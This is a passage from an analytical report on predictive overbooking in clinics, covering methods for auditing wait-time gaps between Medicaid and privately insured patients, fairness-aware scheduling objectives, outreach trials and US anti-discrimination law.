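The method works poorly when staff often ignore the cutoff. *Regression discontinuity analysis for pharmacovigilance* examines a heart disease risk score with a cutoff of 20 for prescribing statins. Doctors prescribed them to 9.7% of patients with a score of 19 and 18.1% of patients with a score of 20. Most patients just above the cutoff therefore got the same treatment as those just below it, so a small error in the outcome becomes a large error in the estimated effect. In practices that followed the guideline more closely, the figures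 were 13.3% and 32.7%.

No published study appears to have used a cutoff comparison to measure waits under predictive overbooking. The closest example concerns a different Epic score, which predicts whether a hospital patient's condition will worsen. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) studied a Stanford hospital where a score of 65 out of 100 triggered an alert to the patient's nurse and physician. Among patients near the cutoff, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in emergencies such as transfers to intensive care. The confidence interval was wide (0.8 to 20.1 points) because fewer than 1,000 of the nearly 10,000 patients had scores within seven points of the cutoff.

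The researchers' checks would also suit a scheduling audit. They looked for an unusual number of patients with scores just above or below 65, which could mean someone was manipulating scores. They confirmed that patients on each side had similar ages and illnesses. They also repeated the analysis on scores the system had calculated but not shown to clinicians, and found no significant jump. A clinic could do the same with no-show scores from the months before it began to double-book.

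If the clinic changes its cutoff during the study, auditors have to compare patients from the same period. *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, a study plan for a tool that predicts falls, handles this by grouping patients by arrival date.

Marshfield's cutoff of 0.4 might allow such a comparison, but the one-in-six rule that Shour and colleagues describe applies to a clinician's whole day, not to one patient's slot. If the software rounds down, a clinician with five flagged appointments gets no extra patient and a clinician with six gets one. Auditors could therefore find the sixth-highest score on each clinician's daily schedule and compare days when it was just above 0.4 with days when it was just below. This would measure the effect of an extra booking on everyone seen that day, and auditors could calculate it separately for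 each payer.

A cutoff comparison measures how much double-booking delays patients near the cutoff. To estimate how much double-booking adds to the gap between payers, auditors have to multiply that delay by the difference in how often each payer's patients are double-booked, as they do for the slot part of the gap. This assumes that double-booking delays patients far above the cutoff by the same amount, which may not be true.

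### Comparing clinics that start at different times

A health system that introduces predictive overbooking at one clinic before another can compare how the gap in waits between Medicaid and privately insured patients changes at each. Suppose Medicaid patients initially wait one minute longer at both clinics. After the first clinic starts predictive overbooking, its gap rises to three minutes, while the other clinic's gap rises to 1.5 minutes over the same months. The estimated effect on the gap is (3 − 1) − (1.5 − 1) = 1.5 minutes.

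Subtracting the other clinic's change removes the effects of causes common to both clinics, such as a bad winter or a change in Medicaid enrollment. A before-and-after comparison at the first clinic alone would have counted the full two minutes as the scheduler's effect. The estimate also reflects how the scheduler was used in practice, including when staff overrode it.

Auditors can estimate the scheduler's effect by comparing how the gap in waits between insurance groups changes at clinics that adopt it and at clinics that don't. The estimate is correct only if the two gaps would have changed equally without the scheduler. That is doubtful if managers start with the clinic where no-shows are rising fastest. Auditors can check whether the gaps moved together in the year before adoption, and they should compare new users with clinics that have not started yet. A clinic that adopted the scheduler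 earlier is a poor comparison if its own gap is still growing.

What the comparison measures also depends on whether the clinic overbooked before it had scores. Ardent's clinicians did, so a comparison there would isolate the effect of using scores to choose which slots to overbook. At a clinic that had never overbooked, the comparison would also include the effect of overbooking itself.

Gallo and colleagues studied a staggered rollout, in which four hospital units began using the alert on three dates in 2021. They chose the cutoff comparison over comparing changes over time, arguing that it needs fewer assumptions. In *Using overbooking to manage no-shows in an Italian healthcare center* (2018), Parente, Salvatore and colleagues assessed an overbooking algorithm, partly with data from its use in practice. Their stated aim was to test whether the algorithm was effective, not to compare waits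 by payer.

### Randomizing who shares a slot

The most direct test is to have the software choose at random which eligible patients share a slot when a clinic needs to double-book. On average, the patients it picks don't differ from the other eligible patients in lateness, type of visit or anything else, so a difference in waits between the two groups comes from sharing a slot.

Which patients are eligible to share a slot affects both how often two patients show up for the same slot and what the clinic learns. If every patient in the made-up clinic is eligible, Medicaid and privately insured patients have the same chance of sharing, and the clinic can see whether the gap disappears. But according to their scores, two randomly chosen patients would both come 61% of the time, compared with 36% for two patients who each have a score of 40%. If only high-scoring patients are eligible, both patients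 show up less often, but three quarters of the eligible patients are on Medicaid. The trial would then measure how much sharing lengthens a wait, but most of the payer gap would remain.

To test the scores themselves, a clinic could instead randomize whole sessions, using individual scores in some and one common show probability in others. This would be a real-world version of the replay, with timed waits. It also avoids a problem with randomizing individual patients, where a collision can delay people later in the session who were not picked.

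If sharing a slot adds 13 minutes to the wait and individual waits have a standard deviation of 20 minutes, a trial would need fewer than 40 attending patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. But finding out whether sharing adds two minutes more for Medicaid patients than for privately insured ones would take about 3,100 attending patients in each of four groups.

Gallo and colleagues note that cost, technical problems and ethical concerns can make randomized trials impractical for hospitals. The ethical objection is weaker when a clinic already double-books and randomizes only among patients it would consider for a shared slot anyway. Some patients will wait under either method, and a random draw among patients with similar scores would not increase the expected number of slots in which both patients show up. Staff would still have to follow the draw, because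 a receptionist who quietly moves certain patients out of shared slots would bring back the differences randomization is meant to remove.

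## Ways to remove the disparity

A clinic whose scheduler makes Medicaid patients wait longer can change the no-show model, change what the optimizer minimizes, or stop using no-show scores to assign slots. Samorani and colleagues tested changes to the model and the optimizer on records from the clinic where they calculated the 30% racial gap, and a change to the optimizer worked best. In trials by several other teams, clinics contacted patients with high no-show scores to help them attend. Most trials reduced no-shows, though usually by only a few percentage points.

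### Four changes tested on one clinic's records

Shanklin and colleagues summarize the results for the four changes. In the table, the gap is the percentage difference between the average waits of Black patients and other patients. The loss of schedule quality is measured against standard predictive overbooking.

| Change | Part changed | Gap in waits | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|---|
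| None | | about 30% | |
| Same show probability for everyone | Model | 0% | 14% |
| No socioeconomic inputs | Model | 10% | 4% |
| Minimize the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Optimizer | Not statistically significant | 1% |
| Minimize the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | Optimizer | 8% | 4% |

The abstract of the original study supports this ranking. It says the race-aware objective removes the disparity at a similar schedule cost, and concludes that methods that ignore race "fail to obtain both efficiency and fairness". Shanklin and colleagues view the individual objective more favorably, writing that it largely avoids the trade-off. The results fit the harsher view better, because this objective did barely better than simply removing the socioeconomic inputs. Samorani told Healthcare Brew that the race-aware method did not decrease efficiency, which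 is close to the reported 1% loss.

A percentage gap in waits can close because Black patients wait less or because everyone else waits more. Shanklin and colleagues give no waits in minutes, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

### Why removing inputs leaves a gap

Giving every patient the same show probability is the least efficient of the four changes, because the optimizer will often book two reliable patients into the same slot and both will come.

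Removing zip code, marital status and employment status from the model keeps most of the efficiency, but the model still uses past no-shows, which differ between groups. The same problem would arise with insurance. *Personal, health system, and geosocial disparities in appointment nonadherence*, a study of family medicine clinics in Pennsylvania, found that the odds of a no-show were 64% higher for Medicaid patients than for commercially insured patients, and 32% higher for uninsured patients. Those figures account for age, language, ethnicity and other personal and neighborhood factors. A model that left out all of those factors would therefore still use records in which Medicaid patients have more past no-shows.

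Attendance history can also make the other inputs almost redundant. *Optimizing Number and Timing of Appointment Reminders* (2018) describes a model for primary care patients at Kaiser Permanente Colorado, a health system that also insures its patients. The full model had an AUC of 0.93, and a version using only the number of recently missed visits had an AUC of 0.92. Both figures are unusually high and may not apply elsewhere. Where history alone predicts attendance nearly as well as the full model, a clinic can delete the sensitive inputs and still rank patients in almost the same order.

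The clinic could also remove past no-shows from the model's inputs. It would then lose what is usually its best predictor, and the scores would move toward a single average for everyone, making scheduling less efficient.

### Two fairness objectives

The standard schedule cost counts the total waiting time of all patients. Both fairness objectives replace that term and leave idle time and overtime unchanged. With payer in place of race, one way to write the new waiting terms is:

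group objective: w₁ × n × max(average Medicaid wait, average private wait)

individual objective: w₁ × n × (longest expected wait of any one patient)

Waits are counted only for patients who attend, and n is the expected number of those patients. Multiplying by n keeps the waiting term on the same scale as before, so the clinic doesn't have to change its weights.

The five-patient example, in which a and b have private insurance and c, d and e are on Medicaid, shows how the two objectives differ. With weights of 1 for waiting, 1 for idle time and 1.5 for overtime, the best schedules are:

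| Objective | Schedule (9:00; 9:30; 10:00; 10:30) | Medicaid wait | Private wait | Overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | a; b; d and e; c | 11.9 min | 0 min | 10.3 min |
| Group | a; c; d and e; b | 7.0 min | 7.4 min | 13.2 min |
| Individual | a; b; c; d and e | 7.0 min | 0 min | 14.7 min |

The group objective moves c to an early slot and puts b right after the shared one, so a privately insured patient bears part of the delay. That swap does not improve the individual objective, because whoever attends the appointment after the shared slot can expect to wait 14.7 minutes, regardless of insurance. The individual objective instead moves the shared slot to the end of the session, so no one is scheduled after it. This shortens the longest expected wait, but Medicaid patients still bear all of the waiting. An objective that ignores group membership can therefore reduce a gap without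 closing it.

Measured by the standard schedule cost, the group schedule is 19% worse and the individual schedule is 1% worse. At the real clinic, the group objective had the lower schedule cost. The difference probably comes from the size of the example, in which the only way to move a Medicaid patient out of a bad slot is to replace a patient who has a 70% chance of showing up with one who has a 90% chance. A large clinic has many patients with similar scores, and replacing a 70% patient with a 72% patient raises the chance of a collision with another 70% patient from 49% to only 50.4%.

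A weakness of the group objective is that it ignores the better-off group's waits until they become the longest. If the combined weight on idle time and overtime is 5 instead of 2.5, the standard objective still chooses the schedule in the first row of the table, but the group objective now double-books d and e at 9:00, followed by c, a and b. Medicaid patients wait 11.9 minutes, as before, and privately insured patients wait 9.8 minutes instead of none, so the gap shrinks without making any patient better off.

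A clinic can guard against this by keeping some weight on everyone's waiting time. If it adds all patients' total wait to the objective at half the usual weight, the optimizer puts d and e at 10:30. The Medicaid wait then falls to 7.0 minutes, and privately insured patients don't wait.

### Applying the group objective to payers

Shannon Harris, who co-wrote the study with Samorani and colleagues, said in the university interview that a clinic could examine its policies by any demographic or socioeconomic factor, and gave a "sex-aware" schedule as an example. A payer-aware objective would follow the same logic, but no published study appears to have tested one. The 1% loss of efficiency was found for race at one clinic and may not hold for payers.

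A race-aware objective would not indirectly remove the insurance disparity either. In the national visit data on payer and race, Black patients made only about 23% of Medicaid visits, so an optimizer could equalize waits by race and still leave most Medicaid patients in worse slots.

Grouping patients by payer also creates practical problems that grouping them by race does not. A patient's insurance can change between booking and the visit, so the clinic would have to decide whether to recalculate the schedule. There are usually at least four payer groups, and some are small. If a session has only one self-pay patient, that patient's expected wait is the group's average, and the optimizer might rearrange the whole session to shorten it. Averaging each group's waits over a week would reduce this problem.

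A payer-aware optimizer also needs a payer field, which the standard one doesn't have. Someone could later use that field to shorten waits for patients whose insurers pay most. A clinic that adopts the objective would need to record its settings and keep auditing actual waits.

### Quotas and waiting-time limits

Shanklin and colleagues also describe quotas, which limit the schedules available to the optimizer. If 30% of patients are Black, for example, the clinic could require that Black patients get at least 20% of the desirable slots and other patients at least 60%. A version that doesn't use race would reserve at least 20% of the desirable slots for the third of patients with the highest no-show risk. They present no results for either quota.

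A quota on undesirable slots can barely reduce the schedule's efficiency at first, then reduce it more as the quota tightens. In the made-up clinic with ten patients per session, the optimizer fills the three undesirable places from the four patients with a no-show score of 40%, three of whom are on Medicaid. As in the replay, 45% of Medicaid patients and 15% of privately insured patients get these places.

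If the clinic allows at most two Medicaid patients per session in undesirable slots, the optimizer can give the remaining place to the privately insured patient with the same 40% score. The share of patients in undesirable slots becomes 40% for Medicaid and 20% for private insurance, and the expected cost doesn't change. Equal shares of 30% are harder to reach, because half the sessions would need a second privately insured patient in an undesirable slot, and the only ones left have a 10% score. If that patient goes right after the shared slot, the chance that a collision delays the next patient rises from 22% to 32%.

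Equal shares of undesirable slots don't guarantee equal waits, since some of these slots are worse than others. A clinic could meet its quota by giving privately insured patients the shared slots at the end of the day and Medicaid patients the ones in the middle of a busy morning.

Another approach is to guarantee each patient a maximum wait, set in advance, as in *Robust Appointment Scheduling with Waiting Time Guarantees* (2024). A clinic could base the maximum on studies of how long people are willing to wait. The guarantee protects everyone from very long delays without using race or payer, but it doesn't limit how often delays happen. In the five-patient example, where every delay lasts exactly 30 minutes, a 20-minute guarantee would rule out double-booking altogether, while a 30-minute guarantee would allow all the unequal schedules. A guarantee would do more in a clinic where several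 delays can add up.

### Using scores to help patients attend

If a clinic uses the scores only to decide whom to call, as UCSF did, nobody gets a worse slot because of them. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) reviews what happened when health systems acted on such predictions. It cites a rapid systematic review in which calls to patients with high scores cut no-shows by a median of 39% in three trials with 4,959 appointments. Targeted text messages cut no-shows by 9% in a trial of 158,669 appointments, and patient navigators, who help people deal with obstacles to care, cut them by 45% in another trial.

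MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, ran a trial between January and September 2022. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers use AI to improve access to clinics for minorities* (2023), the trial covered adult internal medicine patients with a predicted no-show risk of at least 15%. Schedulers called a random selection of these patients and offered transport or a telehealth visit to those who mentioned an obstacle to attending. Flagel lists 2,858 patients assigned to calls and 2,982 in the comparison group.

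Shah and colleagues, also in Flagel's review, randomized 2,247 patients with a predicted no-show risk above 15% in academic primary care, probably at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The Kaiser trial included 54,066 patients at 25 clinics in late 2016 and compared one automated reminder, sent either three days or one day before the visit, with reminders on both days. The researchers used the no-show model to break down the results by predicted risk, not to choose whom to remind.

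*From prediction to practice* reports a more recent test, which the University Hospital of Zurich ran in 2023 and published in August 2026. A member of staff called patients with a high predicted risk of missing an MRI scan three to five working days ahead. The no-show rates in the four trials were:

| Trial | With the extra contact | Without it | Patients per no-show avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth, all patients | 33% | 36% | about 33 |
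| MetroHealth, Black patients | 36% | 42% | about 17 |
| Shah and colleagues | 22.8% | 29.2% | about 16 |
| Kaiser, highest-risk quarter (two reminders or only the one-day reminder) | 20.5% | 24.2% | about 27 |
| Zurich | 21.9% | 22.0% | |

The MetroHealth result is the best evidence that outreach can narrow a gap between groups, since the calls helped Black patients more than the average patient. Black patients' no-show rate fell from 42% to 36%, a relative reduction of about 14%. Medical Xpress reports a 36% reduction, almost certainly by mistaking the new rate for the size of the drop. Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said that minority patients were more likely to pick up the phone.

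The Zurich trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 274 patients in the call group and 460 in the control group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 6 percentage points, which includes the effect at MetroHealth. Only 158 of the 274 patients answered, and staff did not systematically try the others again. The control group was also only partly randomized, because high-risk patients identified on days without calls were assigned to it without randomization.

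Patients who answered the call in Zurich missed 18.4% of their scans, compared with 26.7% for those who didn't. The call may not have caused the difference, since people who answer their phones may be more reliable anyway. If a clinic double-booked everyone it couldn't reach, it would put most of them at risk of a longer wait, since about 73% of the unreached patients came.

In the Kaiser trial, extra reminders were worthwhile mainly for patients at high risk of missing a visit. Among the other three quarters of patients, who missed 0.4% of visits, the clinic had to send 1,328 people a second reminder to prevent one no-show. The second reminder didn't reduce satisfaction with the visit. High-risk patients who got both reminders still missed a fifth of their visits, and the researchers recommended calls from staff or navigators for this group.

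Fewer studies report results by payer. *Personal Phone Calls Lead to Decreased Rates of Missed Appointments* compares the year before and the year after a practice for adolescents and young adults introduced personal calls in February 2017. The rate of missed appointments fell from 27.6% to 25.2% among publicly insured patients and from 16.2% to 14.2% among privately insured patients. The gap between the groups barely changed, from 11.4 to 11.0 percentage points. If the practice had also used no-show scores to decide whom to double-book, its publicly insured patients would probably still have had the higher scores. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

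Reminders may do little for patients whose obstacles are practical. *Nudging New York* examined 53,149 visits at 11 facilities of a community health center network and found that a reminder had minimal effect. The strongest predictor of no-shows was whether the visit was with a clinician who has a regular list of patients, followed by the number of days until the appointment. A clinic can change both, although the study was observational and didn't test whether changing them would help.

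Rides and video visits address practical obstacles more directly. MetroHealth offered both, but its published results don't separate their effect from the call's. None of the other trials Flagel lists tested either one alone.

Nobody has shown that a clinic needs a no-show score to get these benefits. Flagel reports that no study has directly compared targeted reminders with untargeted ones. In a randomized trial at 14 Israeli hospitals, changing the wording of a text message cut no-shows from 21.1% to 14.2% without any prediction. Reports of much larger effects from predictive outreach usually come from weaker studies. A primary care network in the United Arab Emirates reported that no-shows fell by half after staff began to contact high-risk patients, but the study had no comparison group, and half of its authors had ties to the vendor.

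### Costs and objections

Critics of race-aware scheduling worry that it brings race back into decisions that software was supposed to make without it. Shanklin and colleagues reply that ignoring race helps preserve existing inequalities. Their answer is strongest where the standard system already produces a racial gap, because leaving race out of the formula doesn't close it. But it doesn't settle whether a clinic may lawfully use race or payer to assign slots, or whether patients would accept the practice. Harris expects some patients to question the need for a change and others to be offended that the bias occurred.

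Individual patients could also object to a payer-aware schedule. Two patients with the same no-show score may get different slots because one has private insurance. The equal-score test in an audit would correctly detect this as an explicit payer rule, and the clinic would have to argue that more equal average waits justify treating the two patients differently. A quota has the same problem whenever it changes who gets a slot.

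Outreach avoids this objection but takes staff time. Too few staff was part of the reason MetroHealth didn't call every patient. If each call took five minutes, including unanswered attempts, preventing one no-show would have taken nearly three hours at MetroHealth, or about 80 minutes at the rate Shah and colleagues found. Automated messages are much cheaper, but they don't arrange rides. MetroHealth still judged the calls worthwhile and continued them after the trial.

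Many slots also stay empty despite outreach. At MetroHealth, a third of the high-risk patients assigned to receive calls still missed their visits. Peng points out that overbooking does nothing for the patient who misses care, but lets someone else use the time. Amalina and An cite a comparison in which modest overbooking met more of the demand for appointments than open access, a system that keeps slots free for patients who call at short notice. Overbooking also led to more overtime and longer waits in the clinic.

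A clinic that stops overbooking may make patients wait more days for an appointment. Suppose it has 20 slots a day and receives 22 requests. Without overbooking, the backlog grows by two patients a day, and after 50 working days new patients wait an extra five working days. Booking 22 patients a day would keep the backlog from growing. If a quarter of them missed their visits, an average of 16 or 17 would come each day, well within the clinic's capacity. Medicaid patients with few other clinics to choose from would probably suffer most from a growing backlog.

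This is a strong argument for some overbooking, but a weaker one for choosing the patients by score. Flagel reports that the systematic review found only three studies on the effects of predictive overbooking, and that their evidence was of very low certainty. A clinic could also use the scores only to decide how many extra patients to book each day, as St. Thomas does for each hour, and choose at random which patients share a slot. That would remove the difference between payers within a session, but the clinic would have to accept more collisions or book fewer extra patients.

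## What discrimination law covers

Making Medicaid patients wait longer does not by itself break federal civil rights law. The main federal law against discrimination in health care covers race, color, national origin, sex, age and disability, but not type of insurance. Longer waits for Medicaid patients can still indicate a gap by race or disability, because Black and Hispanic patients are more likely than white patients to be on Medicaid, and some people qualify for Medicaid through a disability. But since December 2025, federal agencies have repealed rules that would have let them act on unintended racial gaps.

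### Protected traits

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2024), that includes any provider that takes Medicare payments, so the law likely covers nearly all clinics. The regulations, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), apply to "all of the operations" of a hospital, clinic or physician's practice, which would include scheduling. As of July 16, 2026, they listed only the six traits above. They define national origin to include the linguistic characteristics of a group, so a no-show model that uses a patient's language, as Marshfield's does, comes close to using a protected trait.

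A gap by payer is weak evidence of a gap by race. Suppose 23.2% of a clinic's Black patients and 9.1% of its white patients are on Medicaid, as in the national visit data. If the model from the threshold example flags 40% of Medicaid patients and 15% of others, whatever their race, it would flag 20.8% of Black patients and 17.3% of white patients. The gap would be 25 points by payer and 3.5 points by race, and an audit would need about 50 appointments per group to detect the first and about 1,900 to detect the second. The racial gap would be larger if attendance also differed by race among patients with the same insurance, so a clinic has to compare flag rates by race directly.

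Discrimination law also covers disability and age. At the VA clinic in Los Angeles, patients with mood or substance use disorders were less likely to attend, and some of these conditions count as disabilities. At Marshfield, patients in their twenties missed visits about four times as often as patients over 60, so a score would tend to put young adults in shared slots. The rules on age are less strict, because the Age Discrimination Act allows age distinctions that a program reasonably needs to operate normally. A clinic that relied on this exception would have to explain why it needs age, since UCSF's rebuilt model didn't use it and performed about as well as Epic's.

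Section 1557's regulations don't override state or local laws that give additional protection against discrimination on the listed grounds. A state could also prohibit discrimination based on a patient's payer, or write limits on in-clinic waits into its Medicaid contracts. A cap on the number of days until an appointment would not limit time in the waiting room, and a clinic might meet it by overbooking more.

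### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means handling people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a practice which is neutral on its face burdens one group more than another, whatever the reason for adopting it. The same double-booked slot can lead to either claim, depending on how the clinic chose the patient:

| How the clinic chooses whom to double-book | Possible claim by a Black patient |
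|---|---|
| Staff pick Black patients because of their race | Disparate treatment |
| A model uses race or ethnicity as an input | Disparate treatment, and disparate impact if Black patients share slots more often |
| A model uses payer as a deliberate stand-in for race | Disparate treatment |
| A model uses payer or past no-shows only to predict attendance | Disparate impact |

A clinic that openly put Medicaid patients in shared slots would be treating them differently because of their payer. Section 1557 would not forbid this unless the clinic was using payer as a proxy for a protected trait.

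Predictive overbooking mostly fits the last row of the table. In a typical disparate-impact case, the clinic could defend its rule by showing that it serves a legitimate need, such as filling empty slots. The other side could reply that a different method would serve that need nearly as well and do less harm. Samorani and colleagues' simulations would support this reply, because removing the socioeconomic inputs closed most of the racial gap with little loss of efficiency. But the reply helps only where someone can bring a disparate-impact case.

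### The federal rule on decision support tools

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule, 45 CFR 92.210, that prohibits discrimination through "patient care decision support tools", meaning software and other tools that guide care. Since May 1, 2025, clinics have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. In a letter, HHS describes identifying these tools as an ongoing duty.

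The rule almost certainly doesn't apply to ordinary double-booking software. It defines the tools as those that support clinical decision-making, and the department's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) excludes patient scheduling when it is unrelated to clinical decisions affecting patient care. A program that takes into account how urgently a patient needs to be seen arguably supports a clinical decision, but it is hard to argue that a program that only predicts attendance does.

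In the same document, HHS mentioned research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed and inadequate care for patients of lower socioeconomic status, although its footnote cites a Los Angeles business newspaper rather than a study. It asked for comments on whether to extend the rule to such tools. As of July 16, 2026, the definition still covered only tools that support clinical decisions.

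Under an extension, Marshfield would have to identify its no-show model, which uses age, sex, ethnicity and language, but UCSF would not have to identify its rebuilt model, even if the scores still varied by race. HHS said that clinics need not find every tool that uses indirect measures of a protected trait, but should be cautious with tools known to use them. It also said that Section 1557 as a whole prohibits discrimination by proxy.

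The scheduling exclusion applies only to 45 CFR 92.210. Section 1557's general ban on discrimination still covers a clinic's scheduling. A clinic can't pass its responsibility to the vendor, because HHS treats a provider's liability as separate from the developer's.

On October 22, 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulations only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to gender identity. A June 2 notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the other provisions remained in force.

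### Title VI since 2025

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits discrimination by race, color and national origin in federally funded programs. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court said it was beyond dispute that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. One department quoted that passage in the Federal Register in April 2026. The decision also prevented individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. Federal agencies could still enforce their own regulations, which prohibited "methods of administration" with discriminatory effects. A double-booking rule could plausibly have counted as such a method.

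Agencies have since removed those regulations. An executive order in 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Justice Department repealed its own provisions in a rule published in the Federal Register (2025) on December 10. HHS announced the same change on July 23, 2026, with immediate effect. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS did not invite public comment first.

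The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025) called the Justice Department's change "more academic than practical", because individuals already could not sue over disparate impact and the department had stopped pursuing such cases. The HHS change probably matters more to patients, since its Office for Civil Rights handles complaints about clinics. When the Justice Department acted, the health law advocacy group NHeLP argued that disparate-impact rules had let patients challenge harmful delays in treatment without proving intent to discriminate. HHS responded to objections like this by arguing that the rules went beyond the statute and encouraged racial balancing.

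HHS will still consider statistical disparities, together with other evidence, when deciding whether discrimination was intentional. An audit that found longer waits for Black patients could support a case but would rarely be enough on its own. If no-show scores explained the whole gap, the clinic could reply that it was only predicting attendance. The case would be stronger if Black patients got worse slots than white patients with the same score, or if emails showed that managers wanted that result. A clinic that saw the audit and changed nothing would look worse, although knowing about an effect is different from intending it.

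It is less clear whether HHS could act on an unintended racial gap under Section 1557. LeadingAge points out that the July rule changed only the Title VI regulations. The Section 1557 regulations also set a standard no lower than Title VI's, which leaves room for a higher one. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination and its means of enforcement from Title VI, so a clinic would argue that a race claim requires proof of intent there too. The July rule did not change the separate laws on disability and age, so a patient double-booked because of absences linked to a disability may have a better claim than one who can show only a racial gap.

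### Whether patients can sue

Hoffman, a law professor, and Podgurski, a computer scientist, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Discrimination in Health Care* (2020) that algorithms can violate both Title VI and Section 1557 when they worsen health disparities or perpetuate inequities. They define fairness as equal outcomes for patients, equal accuracy and a proportionate allocation of resources, and acknowledge that different kinds of fairness can conflict. A no-show model can be equally accurate for different groups of patients and still lead to a disproportionate allocation of appointment slots.

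The Regulatory Review's *Patient Versus Algorithm* summarizes the article and opens with Epic's no-show model, which it says apparently encouraged providers to double-book low-income patients. There appear to be no published figures on how long patients of different incomes waited at clinics that used the model, so the example illustrates a risk. It also shows a limit of the proposal. Low income is not a protected trait, so even with a right to sue over disparate impact, these patients would have to show that double-booking burdened a group defined by race, disability or another protected trait.

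The main legal obstacle Hoffman and Podgurski identify is that neither Title VI nor Section 1557 lets patients sue over unintentional discrimination. They expect the hurdles to deter many patients from suing, which would leave discriminatory algorithms unchallenged. They want Congress to add an explicit right to sue over disparate impact. Adding it to Title VI could permit lawsuits far beyond health care, so they suggest amending only Section 1557 as a more modest alternative. They also support a proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require organizations to track and report the harmful effects of their tools.

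Patients would also face practical problems. Someone who waits 30 minutes has no way of knowing that a score put them in a shared slot. In 2024, HHS declined to require clinics to tell patients which decision support tools they use, citing the cost and how often the tools change, though it called disclosure a best practice. A half-hour wait is also a small loss to sue over. A reporting law would probably do more about overbooking than a right to sue, because it would not depend on patients discovering why they waited.

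The False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue organizations that obtain federal money dishonestly, is another possible route. Clinics must promise to comply with Section 1557 when they apply for HHS funds, so a whistleblower might argue that a discriminatory schedule made that promise false. Dorsey & Whitney expects such claims to become harder to prove without evidence of intent.

### Whether race-aware scheduling is lawful

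The race-aware objective, which worked best in Samorani and colleagues' simulations, may be the hardest change to defend in court. It can give two patients with the same no-show score different slots because of their race, which an opponent could call disparate treatment. The opponent would probably rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at two universities.

The July 2026 rule makes the defense harder. LeadingAge reports that HHS removed a provision that had let funded programs give special consideration to race to reach groups they were not serving adequately. The head of HHS's civil rights office said the department would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic".

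A clinic could reply that the objective favors no particular race, since it would protect white patients if they were waiting longest. It would also be correcting a gap that its own software created, and nobody would lose access to care. As of July 16, 2026, the Section 1557 regulations still allowed "nondiscriminatory steps" to overcome conditions that limit a group's participation. In its 2024 explanation, HHS also accepted decision support tools that address health disparities, as long as their use isn't discriminatory. But neither settles whether using race to assign slots is discriminatory, as an opponent would argue. The opponent probably has the stronger case under current federal policy.

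Measuring waits by race carries much less risk than scheduling by race. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Attorney General's July 2025 guidance recommended that organizations with federal funding evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Pillsbury considers that recommendation in tension with the Justice Department's later repeal. A clinic could cite the guidance to justify an audit.

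A payer-aware objective avoids the main objection because federal law doesn't stop a clinic from giving Medicaid patients better or worse slots. The clinic's reasons would still matter. If it used payer as an indirect way to shorten Black patients' waits, the government could claim that payer was a proxy for race, although Dorsey & Whitney point out that the Justice Department would have to prove intent. A clinic would be in a safer position if its actual goal was to equalize waits between Medicaid and privately insured patients, or if it chose at random which patients share a slot.
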